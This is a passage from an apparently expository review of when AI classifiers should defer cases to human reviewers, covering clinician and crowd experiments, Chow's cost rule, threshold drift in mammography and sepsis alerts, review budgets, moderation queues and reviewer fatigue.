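Clinicians may have read the message as a "no". If they did, they should have made fewer false-positive diagnoses as well as more false-negative ones, and false-positive diagnoses did fall, from 28% to 21%. But needless treatment didn't fall below its baseline, so the table gives this explanation only modest support.

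The order of the cases is another possible cause. The cases without AI always came first, so anything that changed over the session, such as tiredness, would look like an effect of the AI. False negatives rose by about the same amount in both AI groups, as one would expect if they shared a cause. But both groups missed slightly fewer treatments than before on the 107 reliable predictions, so clinicians hadn't become less willing to treat in general. The comparison between the two AI groups doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random.

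The effects also varied between clinicians, although the subgroups were too small for the researchers to test these differences for significance. Wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and by 10 among physicians. Withholding the predictions restored 13 of the 18 points, but only two of the 10 for physicians. Missed treatment rose by 10 or 11 points in both groups, so longer training gave no protection against it.

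Experience with such tools looked more promising. When advice was withheld, false negatives rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who said they had never used a decision-support tool in practice, and by only two points among the 78 who had. This may not show that practice solves the problem, because the 78 were also older, more often male and more often physicians, and most of them used such tools only rarely or sometimes. The survey also asked about "clinical decision support", which many clinicians would take to include ordinary drug alerts.

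The study was an online survey that took about 20 minutes, and no real patient depended on the answers. It also used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, which favoured selective prediction. A real system would have to rely on its own confidence, so it would show some confident errors and withhold more good advice.

### Two studies more favourable to deferral

Bondi and colleagues found that a deferral message can make people more accurate. They asked 198 people online whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs, all of which the AI system would have deferred. They saw 20 with no message, 20 with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. People were right 61.9% of the time with the deferral message alone and 58.4% with no message, compared with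 the 50% expected from guessing.

Showing people the model's prediction lowered their average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. When the model was right, people mostly agreed with it already, so seeing the prediction raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. When it was wrong, they were close to guessing and easier to sway, and seeing the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. With effects of that size, showing the prediction improves accuracy only if the model is right on more than about 63% of deferred photographs. Bondi and colleagues had picked the photographs so that the model was right on half of them. It was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred, so showing its predictions on all of them would still have slightly lowered accuracy.

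Bondi et al. and Jabbour et al. both found that people were more accurate when an unreliable prediction was hidden than when it was shown, although Jabbour et al. report no significance test for that comparison. Their results differ on whether people who know the system has deferred do as well as people working alone.

Part of the difference may come from the baseline. Jabbour and colleagues measured their baseline before the clinicians had heard of the AI system. In Bondi and colleagues' study, participants knew about the AI from the start and saw photographs with and without the deferral message mixed together. Nobody told them that the model had deferred on every photograph, so they may have assumed that one with no message was easy and looked at it less carefully. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the message made people concentrate harder, but less effort on the other photographs would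 produce the same gap.

The tasks also differed. For each photograph, the system either answered a single question or didn't. The clinicians saw some predictions for a patient and not others, which gave them more room to read something into a missing prediction. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result will hold for other data or for people with more expertise. They gave two experts the same survey, and the deferral message helped both, though the pattern across the four conditions was slightly different.

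In an experiment with 196 participants, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI model delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the gains to self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to do the task.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the clinical one, because the comparison was different. As Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) explain in *Too Much of the Same*, Hemmer and colleagues compared people working on deferred cases with people working on randomly drawn cases, so some of the gain could come from getting cases that suit people better. Knowing about the delegation didn't remove the gains, which suggests that telling people about a deferral is harmless in at least some tasks.

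### When most of the deferred cases are alike

A deferral system also determines the mix of cases a reviewer sees. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods, including a simple confidence threshold, and found that all three deferred rare classes disproportionately. One test used chest X-rays, where pneumothorax (collapsed lung) was the rare class and made up 3.2% of the training images. When set to defer about 10% of all cases, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of the pneumothorax cases.

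The researchers got the same pattern when they made one type of galaxy rare in the training data by removing images of it. That type's share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% under two of the methods, and from 46% to 67% under the third.

Deferring a rare class more often isn't necessarily over-deferral. A model that has seen few collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) is likely to be bad at recognising them, and a radiologist may be much better. The common class can still make up most of the reviewer's queue. If 1,000 new X-rays had the same mix as the training data, about 32 would show a pneumothorax, and the system would defer between 12 and 16 of them along with about 85 other images.

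Pesenti and colleagues tested how an unbalanced queue affects people's accuracy by having 226 members of the public sort 150 galaxy images into "smooth" and "non-smooth". One group saw equal numbers of each, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and a third saw 90% non-smooth. People did worse on whichever type was in the majority. They classified 62% of smooth galaxies correctly when most of the images were smooth, 72% when the mix was even, and 79% when smooth galaxies were rare.

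Over all 150 images, people with an even mix got 75% right, and the other two groups got 65% and 66%. The researchers report no significant overall effect of the mix (p = 0.735) despite this ten-point drop, probably because their statistical model gives the two types of galaxy equal weight. In the mostly smooth group, for instance, people got 62% of smooth galaxies and 86% of non-smooth ones right, which averages 74%, almost the same as with an even mix. But nine of every ten images in that group were smooth, so people were mostly working on the type they were worse at. The ten-point drop is the more useful figure because a reviewer's total number of errors depends on the cases in the queue.

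The people sorting galaxies were better at the rare type, which is surprising because research on visual search has found that people tend to miss things they rarely see, such as weapons in luggage or cancers in screening mammograms. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that they were behaving like students in a multiple-choice exam who have answered "B" five times in a row and start to doubt the sixth. Someone who expects a roughly even split will begin to call some smooth galaxies non-smooth to break the run. In both lopsided groups, but not with an even mix, people who changed their answer were more likely to be wrong the longer the run before it had been.

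This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, and the experiment may have led people to expect an even split by showing them six examples of each type beforehand. Fatigue is an unlikely cause, because accuracy didn't change over the session. A radiologist knows that most X-rays show no collapsed lung and wouldn't expect an even split, so the older finding that people miss rare things may apply better in a hospital. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the deferred cases may be unevenly mixed, but they haven't tested whether this helps.

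### What simulations leave out

Developers usually estimate how well a deferral system will do by combining the machine's recorded answers on the cases it would keep with a human's recorded answers on the cases it would defer. Raghu and colleagues calculated their 3.5% error rate for retinal photographs this way. According to Hemmer and colleagues, earlier evidence for delegation came from simulations with human predictions that were synthetic or took no account of the case.

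A simulation of that kind can go badly wrong because cases that are hard for a machine are often hard for people too. In the records that Bondi and colleagues used, individual volunteers had been right about 96% of the Serengeti photographs. In the experiment, people were right about 60% of the time on the deferred photographs. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the people were different and the researchers had picked photographs that the model often got wrong, but the gap is too large to ignore. If reviewers in the service with 1,000 cases a day were wrong on 30% of the 100 low-confidence cases instead of 5%, their review would remove ten errors instead of 35.

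A developer can avoid this mistake by using a real person's recorded answer to each deferred case, but those answers still come from people who didn't know that a machine had passed them the case. For the 28 unreliable predictions in the respiratory study, such a simulation would have estimated 62% treatment accuracy and 31% missed treatment when advice was withheld. The actual figures were 55% and 42%. For the Serengeti photographs, the simulation would probably have been too pessimistic, because the deferral message seems to have helped. Since the error can go in either direction, developers can't correct for it with a standard adjustment.

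The galaxy experiment also suggests that when an operator moves the threshold, the reviewers' accuracy may change because the mix of deferred cases changes. An error rate measured at one threshold may therefore be wrong at another, even with the same reviewers and a queue of the same length.

These shifts matter little when the machine is much worse than the reviewer. In the low-confidence band, where the system is wrong on 40% of cases, deferral would still be worthwhile if reviewers did a few percentage points worse than expected. The shifts matter more in the middle band, where the system is wrong on 10% of cases and the reviewers on 5%. If the message and the mix of cases raised the reviewers' error rate to 8%, the 200 reviews would remove four errors instead of ten, or one for every 50 reviews instead of one for every 20. So simulations are least reliable for the cases where the choice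 of threshold is hardest. For those cases, developers need to watch reviewers work through real deferred cases with the real message on the screen, and count missed treatment separately from needless treatment.

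## How is the point of deferral calculated?

The usual method compares the average loss from letting the system answer a case with the loss from having a person review it. Chow (1957) developed it for machines that recognise written characters, assigning a weight to each type of error, to rejection and to correct recognition.

Let e be the probability that the system's answer is wrong, L the cost of an error, and c the cost of a review. An answer costs L if it is wrong and nothing if it is right, so on average it costs e × L. If reviewers never make mistakes, a deferral always costs c. The system should therefore defer when e × L is greater than c, or equivalently when

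e > c / L

This is Chow's rule, and its threshold is c / L. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the system should defer every case with more than a 5% risk of error. The unit of cost doesn't matter, because the rule uses only the ratio.

For a yes-or-no question, the rule gives two cut-offs. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a review is counted as 0.2 times as bad as an error. The system answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" if it is below 20%, and defers in between. It doesn't need exact probabilities far from the cut-offs, since 88% and 96% lead to the same answer. The more probable of two answers has at most a 50% chance of being wrong, so deferral is never worthwhile if a review is more than half as bad as an error.

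### Allowing for reviewers' mistakes

If the reviewer is wrong with probability q, a deferral costs c + q × L. The system should then defer when

e − q > c / L

What matters is how much likelier the system is to be wrong than the reviewer. In the service with 1,000 cases a day, where reviewers are wrong on 5% of cases, a review that costs 1 is worthwhile in each band under these conditions:

| Band | System's error rate minus reviewers' | Defer if an error costs more than |
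| --- | --- | --- |
| Low confidence | 35 points | 2.9 reviews |
| Middle | 5 points | 20 reviews |
| High confidence | −4 points | never |

The daily totals agree:

| Cases deferred | Reviews | Errors | Cost if an error costs 10 | Cost if an error costs 20 | Cost if an error costs 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 67 | 670 | 1,340 | 2,680 |
| Low band | 100 | 32 | **420** | **740** | 1,380 |
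| Low and middle bands | 300 | 22 | 520 | **740** | **1,180** |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

Assuming that reviewers make no mistakes leads to over-deferral, and the loss grows with the cost of an error. If an error costs 15, Chow's original rule sets the threshold at 6.7% and defers the middle band, for a total cost of 630 a day instead of 580. If an error costs 200, the threshold falls to 0.5% and the rule defers everything, which costs 11,000 a day, compared with 4,700 for deferring two bands.

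The calculation also assumes that the hundredth review of the day is no more of a burden than the first, which is false when reviewers are short of time.

### Missed disease and false alarms

A missed disease is usually worse than a false alarm, so *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) sets separate deferral thresholds for "yes" and "no" answers. A wrong "no" is always a miss, so with a perfect reviewer, the system should defer a "no" when its risk of error is above the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss. The threshold for a "yes" uses the cost of a false alarm instead, because a wrong "yes" is always a false alarm. If a miss costs 100, a false alarm 3 and a review 1, the thresholds are 1% for a "no" and 33.3% for a "yes".

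The system defers every case in which the probability of disease is between 1% and 67%. Muric and Minton show that when both errors are equally serious and the number of reviews is fixed, the best cases to review are those closest to 50%. When one error is more serious than the other, the best range can lie mostly on one side of 50%.

The range changes a great deal if the reviewer is fallible. Yu and colleagues put the cost of deferral at

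c + (1 − a) × (p × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm)

where a is the reviewer's accuracy and p the probability of disease. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the cheapest policy at the same costs is to answer "no" below about 1.4%, defer between 1.4% and 13%, and answer "yes" above 13%. For a patient with a 40% chance of disease, an automatic "yes" risks only a false alarm, whereas the reviewer might wrongly clear the patient, at a cost of 100. This assumes that reviewers are equally likely to make either mistake. Reviewers who lean towards caution would miss less, so sending them such cases would make more sense.

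### An environmental test of the rule

Yu and colleagues tried the calculation on a river management problem. Salmon in the Columbia River can suffer when the water is warmer than 18°C. A model used weather and river flow to predict whether the water would exceed that limit each day, and it was right on 92.7% of 1,208 days between August and November from 2015 onwards. A second model, trained on the first one's mistakes, estimated the risk that each prediction was wrong. The researchers chose the costs for illustration and simulated the reviewers.

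A false alarm had a fixed cost of 3 and a review a fixed cost of 1, while the cost of a miss varied from 1 to 500. The system deferred 1.7% of days when the cost of a miss was lowest, and the share rose to 44.0% before levelling off. With a miss at 5, deferral raised the average daily cost from 0.268 to 0.275. Deferral lowered the cost by 19.2% compared with no review when a miss was set at 10, and by 78.4% when it was set at 100.

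The last figure is less impressive than it looks because the comparison is with a model that predicts warm water only when the probability is above 50%, a poor policy when a miss costs 33 times as much as a false alarm. That model's cost was about 2.6 a day. Lowering its cut-off reduced the cost to 0.596 with no reviewers, and deferring 44% of days to a perfect reviewer reduced it only to 0.567. Chow's rule, applied to the first model's confidence, did better, with a cost of 0.416 and 31.0% of days deferred. To judge what review is worth, an operator should therefore compare it with the best automatic policy, because some of the apparent benefit may come from correcting a badly chosen cut-off.

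All these figures assume a perfect reviewer, but Yu and colleagues also simulated reviewers who made random mistakes. With the penalty for a miss still set at 100, a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% with no review to 91.3%. One who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. A reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time to break even, because the first model was right on 93% of the days the system deferred. The system deferred so many correct predictions because, at those settings, a 1% risk of a miss was enough to justify a review.

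Accuracy weights misses and false alarms equally, so it can fall without costs rising. Even with a reviewer who was right only 70% of the time, the daily cost was 1.994, compared with 2.6 for the model with the 50% cut-off. When the rule took the reviewer's accuracy into account, it deferred 36.8% of days instead of 44.0%, and the cost fell to 1.563. For a fixed set of deferred days, cost rises linearly with the reviewer's error rate, so with a reviewer who was right 90% of the time, the daily cost would be about 1.04. That is lower than the original model's cost but higher than the 0.596 achieved by adjusting the cut-off without using a reviewer.

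The exact numbers don't apply to hospitals. The task was also fairly easy, since a model that knew only the month was right on 94.1% of days. The simulated reviewers were equally likely to err on any day, whereas real reviewers tend to make more mistakes on hard cases.

### Setting a threshold without a price

Some operators can't say how many human reviews are worth doing to avoid one error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that this is especially hard when the losses from errors and reviews come in different physical units. An operator can instead cap the error rate on answered cases and have the system answer as many as possible, or fix the share of cases the system must answer and minimise its error rate on those. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends limiting abstentions when nobody can quantify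 their harm precisely but the bottleneck is how quickly someone can process them.

Franc and colleagues prove that both methods lead to a threshold, as Chow's rule does, except that the system may have to choose at random among cases exactly at the threshold. If the 1,000-case service caps errors on answered cases at 3%, it defers the low band and answers the other 900 cases, with 27 errors. If it instead has exactly 200 reviews to use, it defers the low band and a random half of the middle band, and the system and reviewers together make 27 errors.

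A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on answered cases against coverage for each possible deferral threshold. It presents the same information as the accuracy-reject curve in another form, and it also leaves out reviewers' mistakes. Researchers often compare confidence scores by the area under this curve, which is the average error rate on answered cases across all levels of coverage. A hospital that will only run its system at around 90% coverage should look at that part of the curve and can mostly ignore the total area.

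The curve doesn't identify the best threshold. If an operator instead plots the system's errors against the number of deferrals, the steepness of the line at any point equals the threshold there. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) credits this result to Chow's 1970 work. In the example, the first 100 deferrals remove 40 of the system's errors, or 0.4 each, the next 200 remove 0.1 each, and the last 700 remove 0.01 each. These figures match the error rates of the three bands.

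### Training a system around its reviewer

Chow's rule starts with a finished classifier. Learning to defer trains the classifier together with the rule for handing cases over. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, minimise the average over all cases of

(1 − d) × system's loss + d × expert's loss

where d is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers. If the expert's loss is the same fixed amount on every case, the problem reduces to the one Chow solved. If every error costs the same and reviews are free, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer. Adding a fee for each review gives the rule e − q > c / L.

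An operator could also train a classifier in the ordinary way, estimate separately how often the expert is right, and compare the expert's accuracy with the classifier's. Mozannar and Sontag explain that this finds the best policy if the classifier is flexible enough and has enough data, but can fail with a less flexible classifier. In their example, a population has two groups, the expert classifies the larger one perfectly, and the classifier can only separate cases with a straight line. A classifier trained on everyone fits one line to both groups and separates the cases in neither. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller group well.

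Minimising this average directly is feasible only in small problems. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "defer" as one more possible answer and train on a smoother substitute that they prove has the same best solution. Training requires samples of the expert's past decisions, so the method has the same weakness as simulations that use recorded answers. With several experts, *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds each expert's expected loss to a consultation fee and sends the case to the expert with the lowest total.

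Yu and colleagues tested two versions of learning to defer on the river data. These had losses of 1.048 and 1.310 a day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule. But they kept the classifier fixed and trained only the deferral rule, on 707 days of simulated expert decisions, so this wasn't a fair test of joint training.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees that at least a chosen share of sets will contain the right answer. For example, an operator might require that at least 90% of sets contain the right diagnosis. The method uses past cases with known answers to decide how large the sets must be, and the guarantee holds even if there are few past cases. Researchers call the share of sets that contain the right answer "coverage", a term they also use for the share of cases a system answers.

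A natural deferral rule is to answer when the set contains one diagnosis and defer when it contains several. But the 90% is an average over all cases, and accuracy can be lower on the ones the system answers. Suppose that for 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 400 sets contain both answers and 600 contain only one. The sets with both answers must include the correct one, so all 100 permitted failures could fall among the other 600. The system would then be wrong on one in six of the cases it answered, and the guarantee would still hold. It would also hold if most of the failures fell on one group of patients.

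Doku describes newer methods that control other quantities, such as the expected rate of false negatives, which is closer to what a hospital needs. The ordinary guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the past ones used for calibration. Some methods adapt the calibration as the data drift, but Doku argues that they can't fix a confidence score that tracks the wrong kind of uncertainty. None of these guarantees accounts for whether the reviewer would do better than the system.

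### When the threshold stays fixed but the patients change

How well Chow's rule works depends on how accurate its probabilities are. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that the exact probabilities the rule requires cannot be known in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in these probabilities can make the rule perform worse than one with a separate threshold for each class.

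Yu and colleagues measured the harm from overconfidence by deliberately making a model overconfident. The daily loss under Chow's rule was 1.478, compared with 0.566 when they replaced the model's stated confidence with risk estimates learned from its mistakes. On the original model, however, the learned estimates did worse than stated confidence, even though they were slightly better at ranking predictions by how likely they were to be wrong. The threshold for a "no" was a 1% risk, and the researchers had only about 100 mistakes from which to learn to estimate risks that low. Operators who set a high penalty for misses will often face this problem, because the penalty pushes the threshold down to where data on errors are scarcest.

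Equipment can also shift the scores. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) had a commercial AI system score 22,673 Swiss mammograms from 0 to 100. A single cut-off of 23 flagged 23.5% of the images from Siemens machines, 22.7% from GE machines and only 5.0% from Philips machines. Differences between the women probably don't explain this, since radiologists working without AI had found slightly more cancers per 1,000 women on the Philips machines than on the Siemens machines. The cut-off flagged only 21 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips images.

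The best cut-offs were 16 for Philips machines, 30 for GE and 37 for Siemens. Using them reduced the share of all images flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and caught two more of the cancers radiologists had found. Blum and colleagues chose and tested these cut-offs on the same images, so the cut-offs would probably do a little worse on new images. The system still missed eight of the 33 such cancers on Philips machines, and the researchers suggest that some devices may be unsuitable for the system at any threshold.

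A threshold can also go out of date at a single clinic. In winter 2023–24, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system in the background at two London screening services, without affecting anyone's care. They had set its threshold on images from around 2016. After about two weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other for further tests, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The system discriminated as well as before, with a 98% chance that a randomly chosen breast with cancer would score higher than one without.

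Kelly and colleagues reset the threshold, aiming to bring the system's recall rate within two percentage points of the first readers' rate. The system's rate fell to 6.7% at one service but was still 10% at the other, while the readers' rate was 4.7% at both. Newer machines probably contributed to the gap, since a recent machine model had already produced more recalls in the older data. The human readers had also become more selective. The researchers had to judge the threshold by recall rates because nobody yet knew which women would turn out to have cancer.

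A deferral threshold can slip in the same way as the flag and recall thresholds in these two studies, though the result may be too few deferrals instead of too many. When Yu and colleagues applied their river model at ten other stations, it was wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days, yet Chow's rule deferred only 8.2% to 35.6%. They had also built a safeguard to defer any day whose data looked unlike the training data. It deferred every day at all ten stations, which gave the lowest loss at eight of them, assuming perfect reviewers. Deferring everything may be a sensible temporary measure, but the system does no useful work in the meantime.

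An increase in deferrals doesn't always mean that the threshold is wrong. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) measured the share of patients who would trigger warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with the threshold held constant. The share rose from 9% three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though there were 35% fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If the scores were still accurate, Chow's rule would call for more alerts. But Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so some of the increase may have been false alarms. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

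### Who sets the price of an error?

In practice, developers often trade missed cases against interruptions without saying how they weigh the two. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a system whose developers chose a cut-off meant to avoid alert fatigue, because an earlier system had produced so many false alarms that clinicians stopped engaging with it. The new system caught 76% of patients with sepsis instead of the planned 80%. The developers may have been right, but in effect they accepted four more missed patients in every 100 with sepsis in exchange for fewer interruptions.

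A statistical formula can also determine how many false alarms finding one more cancer is worth. Blum and colleagues chose their cut-offs to maximise the sum of sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) and specificity (the share of women without cancer not flagged). With 130 cancers among 22,673 mammograms, finding one more cancer raises that sum as much as 173 more false alarms lower it. With separate cut-offs for each make of machine, the number was about 158 for Siemens and 244 for GE. These numbers differ only because cancers were rarer among the women scanned on GE machines, which is no reason to give more weight to finding each one.

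Published figures can understate how many false alerts people accept to catch one more patient. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the chosen threshold gave six false alerts for every true one. That ratio is an average over all alerts, and alerts just above a threshold are usually less accurate than the rest. Whoever chose the threshold was therefore probably accepting more than six false alerts for each of the last few patients caught.

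The system needs some threshold, and any threshold implies a number of reviews worth doing to prevent one error, though a clinician might object that harm to a patient can't be measured in minutes of a reviewer's time. If the 1,000-case service defers only its low band, that number is between 2.9 and 20. If it also defers the middle band, the number is above 20. Capping the error rate doesn't avoid this trade-off, since Franc and colleagues proved that a cap also leads to a threshold. Reviewing everything doesn't avoid it either, and in this service would cause 50 errors a day instead of 22.

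The objection still has some force, because the price implied by a policy may differ from what anyone believes a patient's health is worth. A service that can afford only 100 reviews a day, for example, may regard every error it lets through as unacceptable. A single price also obscures the fact that the patient suffers from a missed disease while the hospital saves money on the review. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that judging medical AI requires people to state their values openly, instead of leaving them implicit or solely to medical professionals. That is a good reason to publish the price used for deferral and give patients a say in it.

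People don't have to agree on exactly how many reviews an error is worth. Someone who says four and someone who says 18 would both defer only the low band. Someone who says 25 would also defer the middle band, but the disagreement matters little so close to the switching point. If an error is worth 25 reviews, the daily burden of errors and reviews is equivalent to 900 reviews when deferring only the low band and 850 when deferring both.

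## What changes when reviewers are few or tired?

Chow's rule applies to each case separately, regardless of how many cases reviewers have. When a team has limited hours, a threshold that is right for each case on its own can send reviewers more cases than they have time for that day.

The service with 1,000 cases a day makes 32 errors when it defers 100 cases. When it defers 300, the system makes only seven errors, so reviewers can make up to 25 before the total is worse than before. The 200 extra reviews therefore reduce errors only if reviewers' error rate stays below

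(32 − 7) / 300 = 8.3%

If the longer queue pushes their rate up from 5% to 9%, the total is 34 errors instead of 22.

Comparing the system with the reviewer on each case would not reveal this problem. The system is wrong on 10% of middle-band cases, so a reviewer with a 9% error rate still does better. The 200 extra reviews therefore remove two errors. But the same reviewers now get 9% of the 100 low-band cases wrong instead of 5%, which adds four errors.

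The 8.3% is an average over all 300 cases, so it matters how the extra work causes errors. Reviewers who rush to finish 300 cases may do worse on every one. But if they tire gradually and take the low band first, they may keep their error rate at 5% on those 100 cases. Reviewing the other 200 is then worthwhile as long as their error rate on those cases averages less than 10%.

These limits leave out the effort of reviewing. If preventing one error is worth 40 reviews, the 200 extra reviews have to prevent at least five errors, and the limit falls from 8.3% to 6.7%.

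### Spending a fixed number of reviews

A service with a fixed review budget should rank cases by how much a review is expected to save, then review from the top until the budget runs out or the next review would cost more than it is expected to save. The expected saving is (e − q) × L, where e is the system's risk of error, q is the reviewer's, and L is the cost of an error.

When reviews are scarce, each one has an extra cost because it uses time that another case could have had. If s is the net value of one more review, the system should defer when

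e − q > (c + s) / L

Economists call s a shadow price. It is zero when reviewers have time to spare. For the 1,000-case service, with a review costing 1 and an error costing 40, it works out as follows:

| Reviews available | Cases reviewed | Extra cost, s | Gap between e and q needed to defer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 60 of the 100 low-band cases | 13 | 35 points |
| 200 | Low band and half the middle band | 1 | 5 points |
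| 400 | Low and middle bands, 100 reviews unused | 0 | 2.5 points |

As before, the service picks at random among cases exactly at the threshold.

Ranking is easy if all the day's cases are available at once. *Beyond predictive metrics* describes a simulation in which a hospital worker sees the two patients at highest risk each day, excluding anyone already seen. This fixes the workload, but the risk threshold for a visit changes from day to day, so the worker may see a patient who hardly needs it on a quiet day and miss a third patient who badly needs it when many are at high risk.

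When staff can review only a fixed number of cases, a better model helps them catch more of the ones that need attention. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compared two models that predict which patients will return to hospital. The model that used laboratory results ranked a returning patient above a non-returning one about 85% of the time, against 73% for the model without them. Staff saw roughly the same number of patients with either model, but the one with laboratory results predicted far more of the readmissions and saved more money.

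### Net benefit when capacity runs out

Medical researchers often judge a prediction model by its net benefit, which gives credit for each patient it correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × p / (1 − p)

Here TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, n the number of patients, and p the risk above which doctors intervene. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary procedure. Doctors should then intervene when the risk is above 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%, and each false positive cancels a quarter of a true positive.

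The formula counts a patient the model finds as a benefit even if the hospital has no bed for them. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) therefore calculates a "realized net benefit", which counts only what the hospital can achieve with its resources.

Suppose a model flags ten of 100 patients for intensive care, and six of them need it. With a risk threshold p of 20%, the net benefit is 0.06 − 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.05. If the unit has only three beds and gives them to flagged patients in order of arrival, an average of 1.8 beds will go to patients who need them and 1.2 to patients who don't. The realized net benefit is then 0.015. Giving the beds to the three patients at highest risk could raise it to at most 0.03.

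Singh and colleagues distinguish an absolute limit, such as three beds, from a relative one, where the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk. Conversion recovers some of the benefit lost to the limit but raises the cost of each false positive. A deferral service could similarly call in expensive extra reviewers only for its riskiest cases.

### When each deferral delays others

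In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) study what happens to deferred cases while they wait for review. They cite Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

In this model, software immediately keeps or removes each new post and can also queue it for human review. Reviewers never make mistakes, but people view a post for only a limited time, so a late review does less good. The software can identify a post's type but not whether it is harmful. If r is the expected loss per period from relying on the software's best guess, and people view the post for ℓ periods, the total expected loss without review is r × ℓ.

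Suppose one post arrives in each period and reviewers can finish one every two periods. Ideally, they would review half the posts promptly. A platform that never uses its reviewers loses twice as much as one that achieves this ideal. If the platform instead defers every post, the queue grows by one every two periods and waits get longer. Eventually reviewers see only posts that people have stopped viewing, and the platform does no better than it would without them.

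Lykouris and Weng's rule defers a post only if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. They set β to 1 / √(K × the longest viewing time), where K is the number of types. With four types that people view for 10,000 periods each, β is 1/200. The system then defers a post with an expected loss of 0.4 per period if no more than 20 of its type are waiting. If the expected loss is 0.1, the limit is five. The queue length does the job of s in the budget rule, so a longer queue raises the bar for review.

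Compared with an ideal benchmark that has the same review capacity, the rule's average extra loss provably grows at most with the square root of the viewing time. Under the two extreme policies, the extra loss can grow in direct proportion to the viewing time. A fixed threshold can do as badly as having no reviewers, because every post might fall just below it.

The software also learns from reviews, and a queue can prevent it from getting the data it needs. In one example from Lykouris and Weng, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but the software has no data on videos yet. Reviewers take posts from the longest queue, which is always text, so they almost certainly never review a video and the platform keeps them all. Lykouris and Weng fix this by reserving one priority place for a post of a type on which the software has too little data. The review may not be worthwhile for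 that post alone, but it can prevent errors on many later ones.

In the model, reviewers make no mistakes and never tire, so a long queue causes only delay. The model also applies only when a provisional decision can stand while a case waits for review. A platform can leave a post up until someone reviews it, but the model doesn't fit surgery, because a surgeon can't partly perform an operation while waiting for a decision.

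### Reviewers who tire

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* introduces FALCON, a method that expects reviewers to get worse as they work. It assumes that accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp(k × (n − m)))

Here n is the number of cases reviewed so far, m is the number at which accuracy has fallen halfway, and k sets how steeply it falls. In one of the paper's examples, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and has a floor of 70%. In a 200-case session with those settings, accuracy peaks after ten reviews, then falls to 85% after 75 and about 72% after 100.

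FALCON measures a reviewer's workload by counting the cases it has deferred to them in a session. Breaks don't lower the count, which resets to zero before the next session. In this model, each deferral after the warm-up makes the reviewer less accurate on later cases. The system trains on many simulated sessions to learn which cases are worth deferring despite that loss.

The operator also sets lower and upper limits on deferral. To get about 40% coverage, the researchers set them at 55% and 65% of cases. During training, a penalty grows whenever the deferral rate falls outside these limits. The paper describes this as penalising over-deferral and under-deferral, but the limits control only how many cases the system defers. A system within them could still defer the wrong cases, and the lower limit can force it to defer cases that aren't worth reviewing.

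FALCON did better than four earlier methods on all four sets of images. Its accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 74.0% on one set, against 71.0% for the next best method, and it led by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other three. Its lead was larger when reviewers tired quickly. It led by 4.2 points under a fatigue pattern it hadn't specifically trained on, in which reviewers' accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. When reviewers stayed above 80% throughout, it led by 2.5 points, and dividing the work was no better than giving it all to one side.

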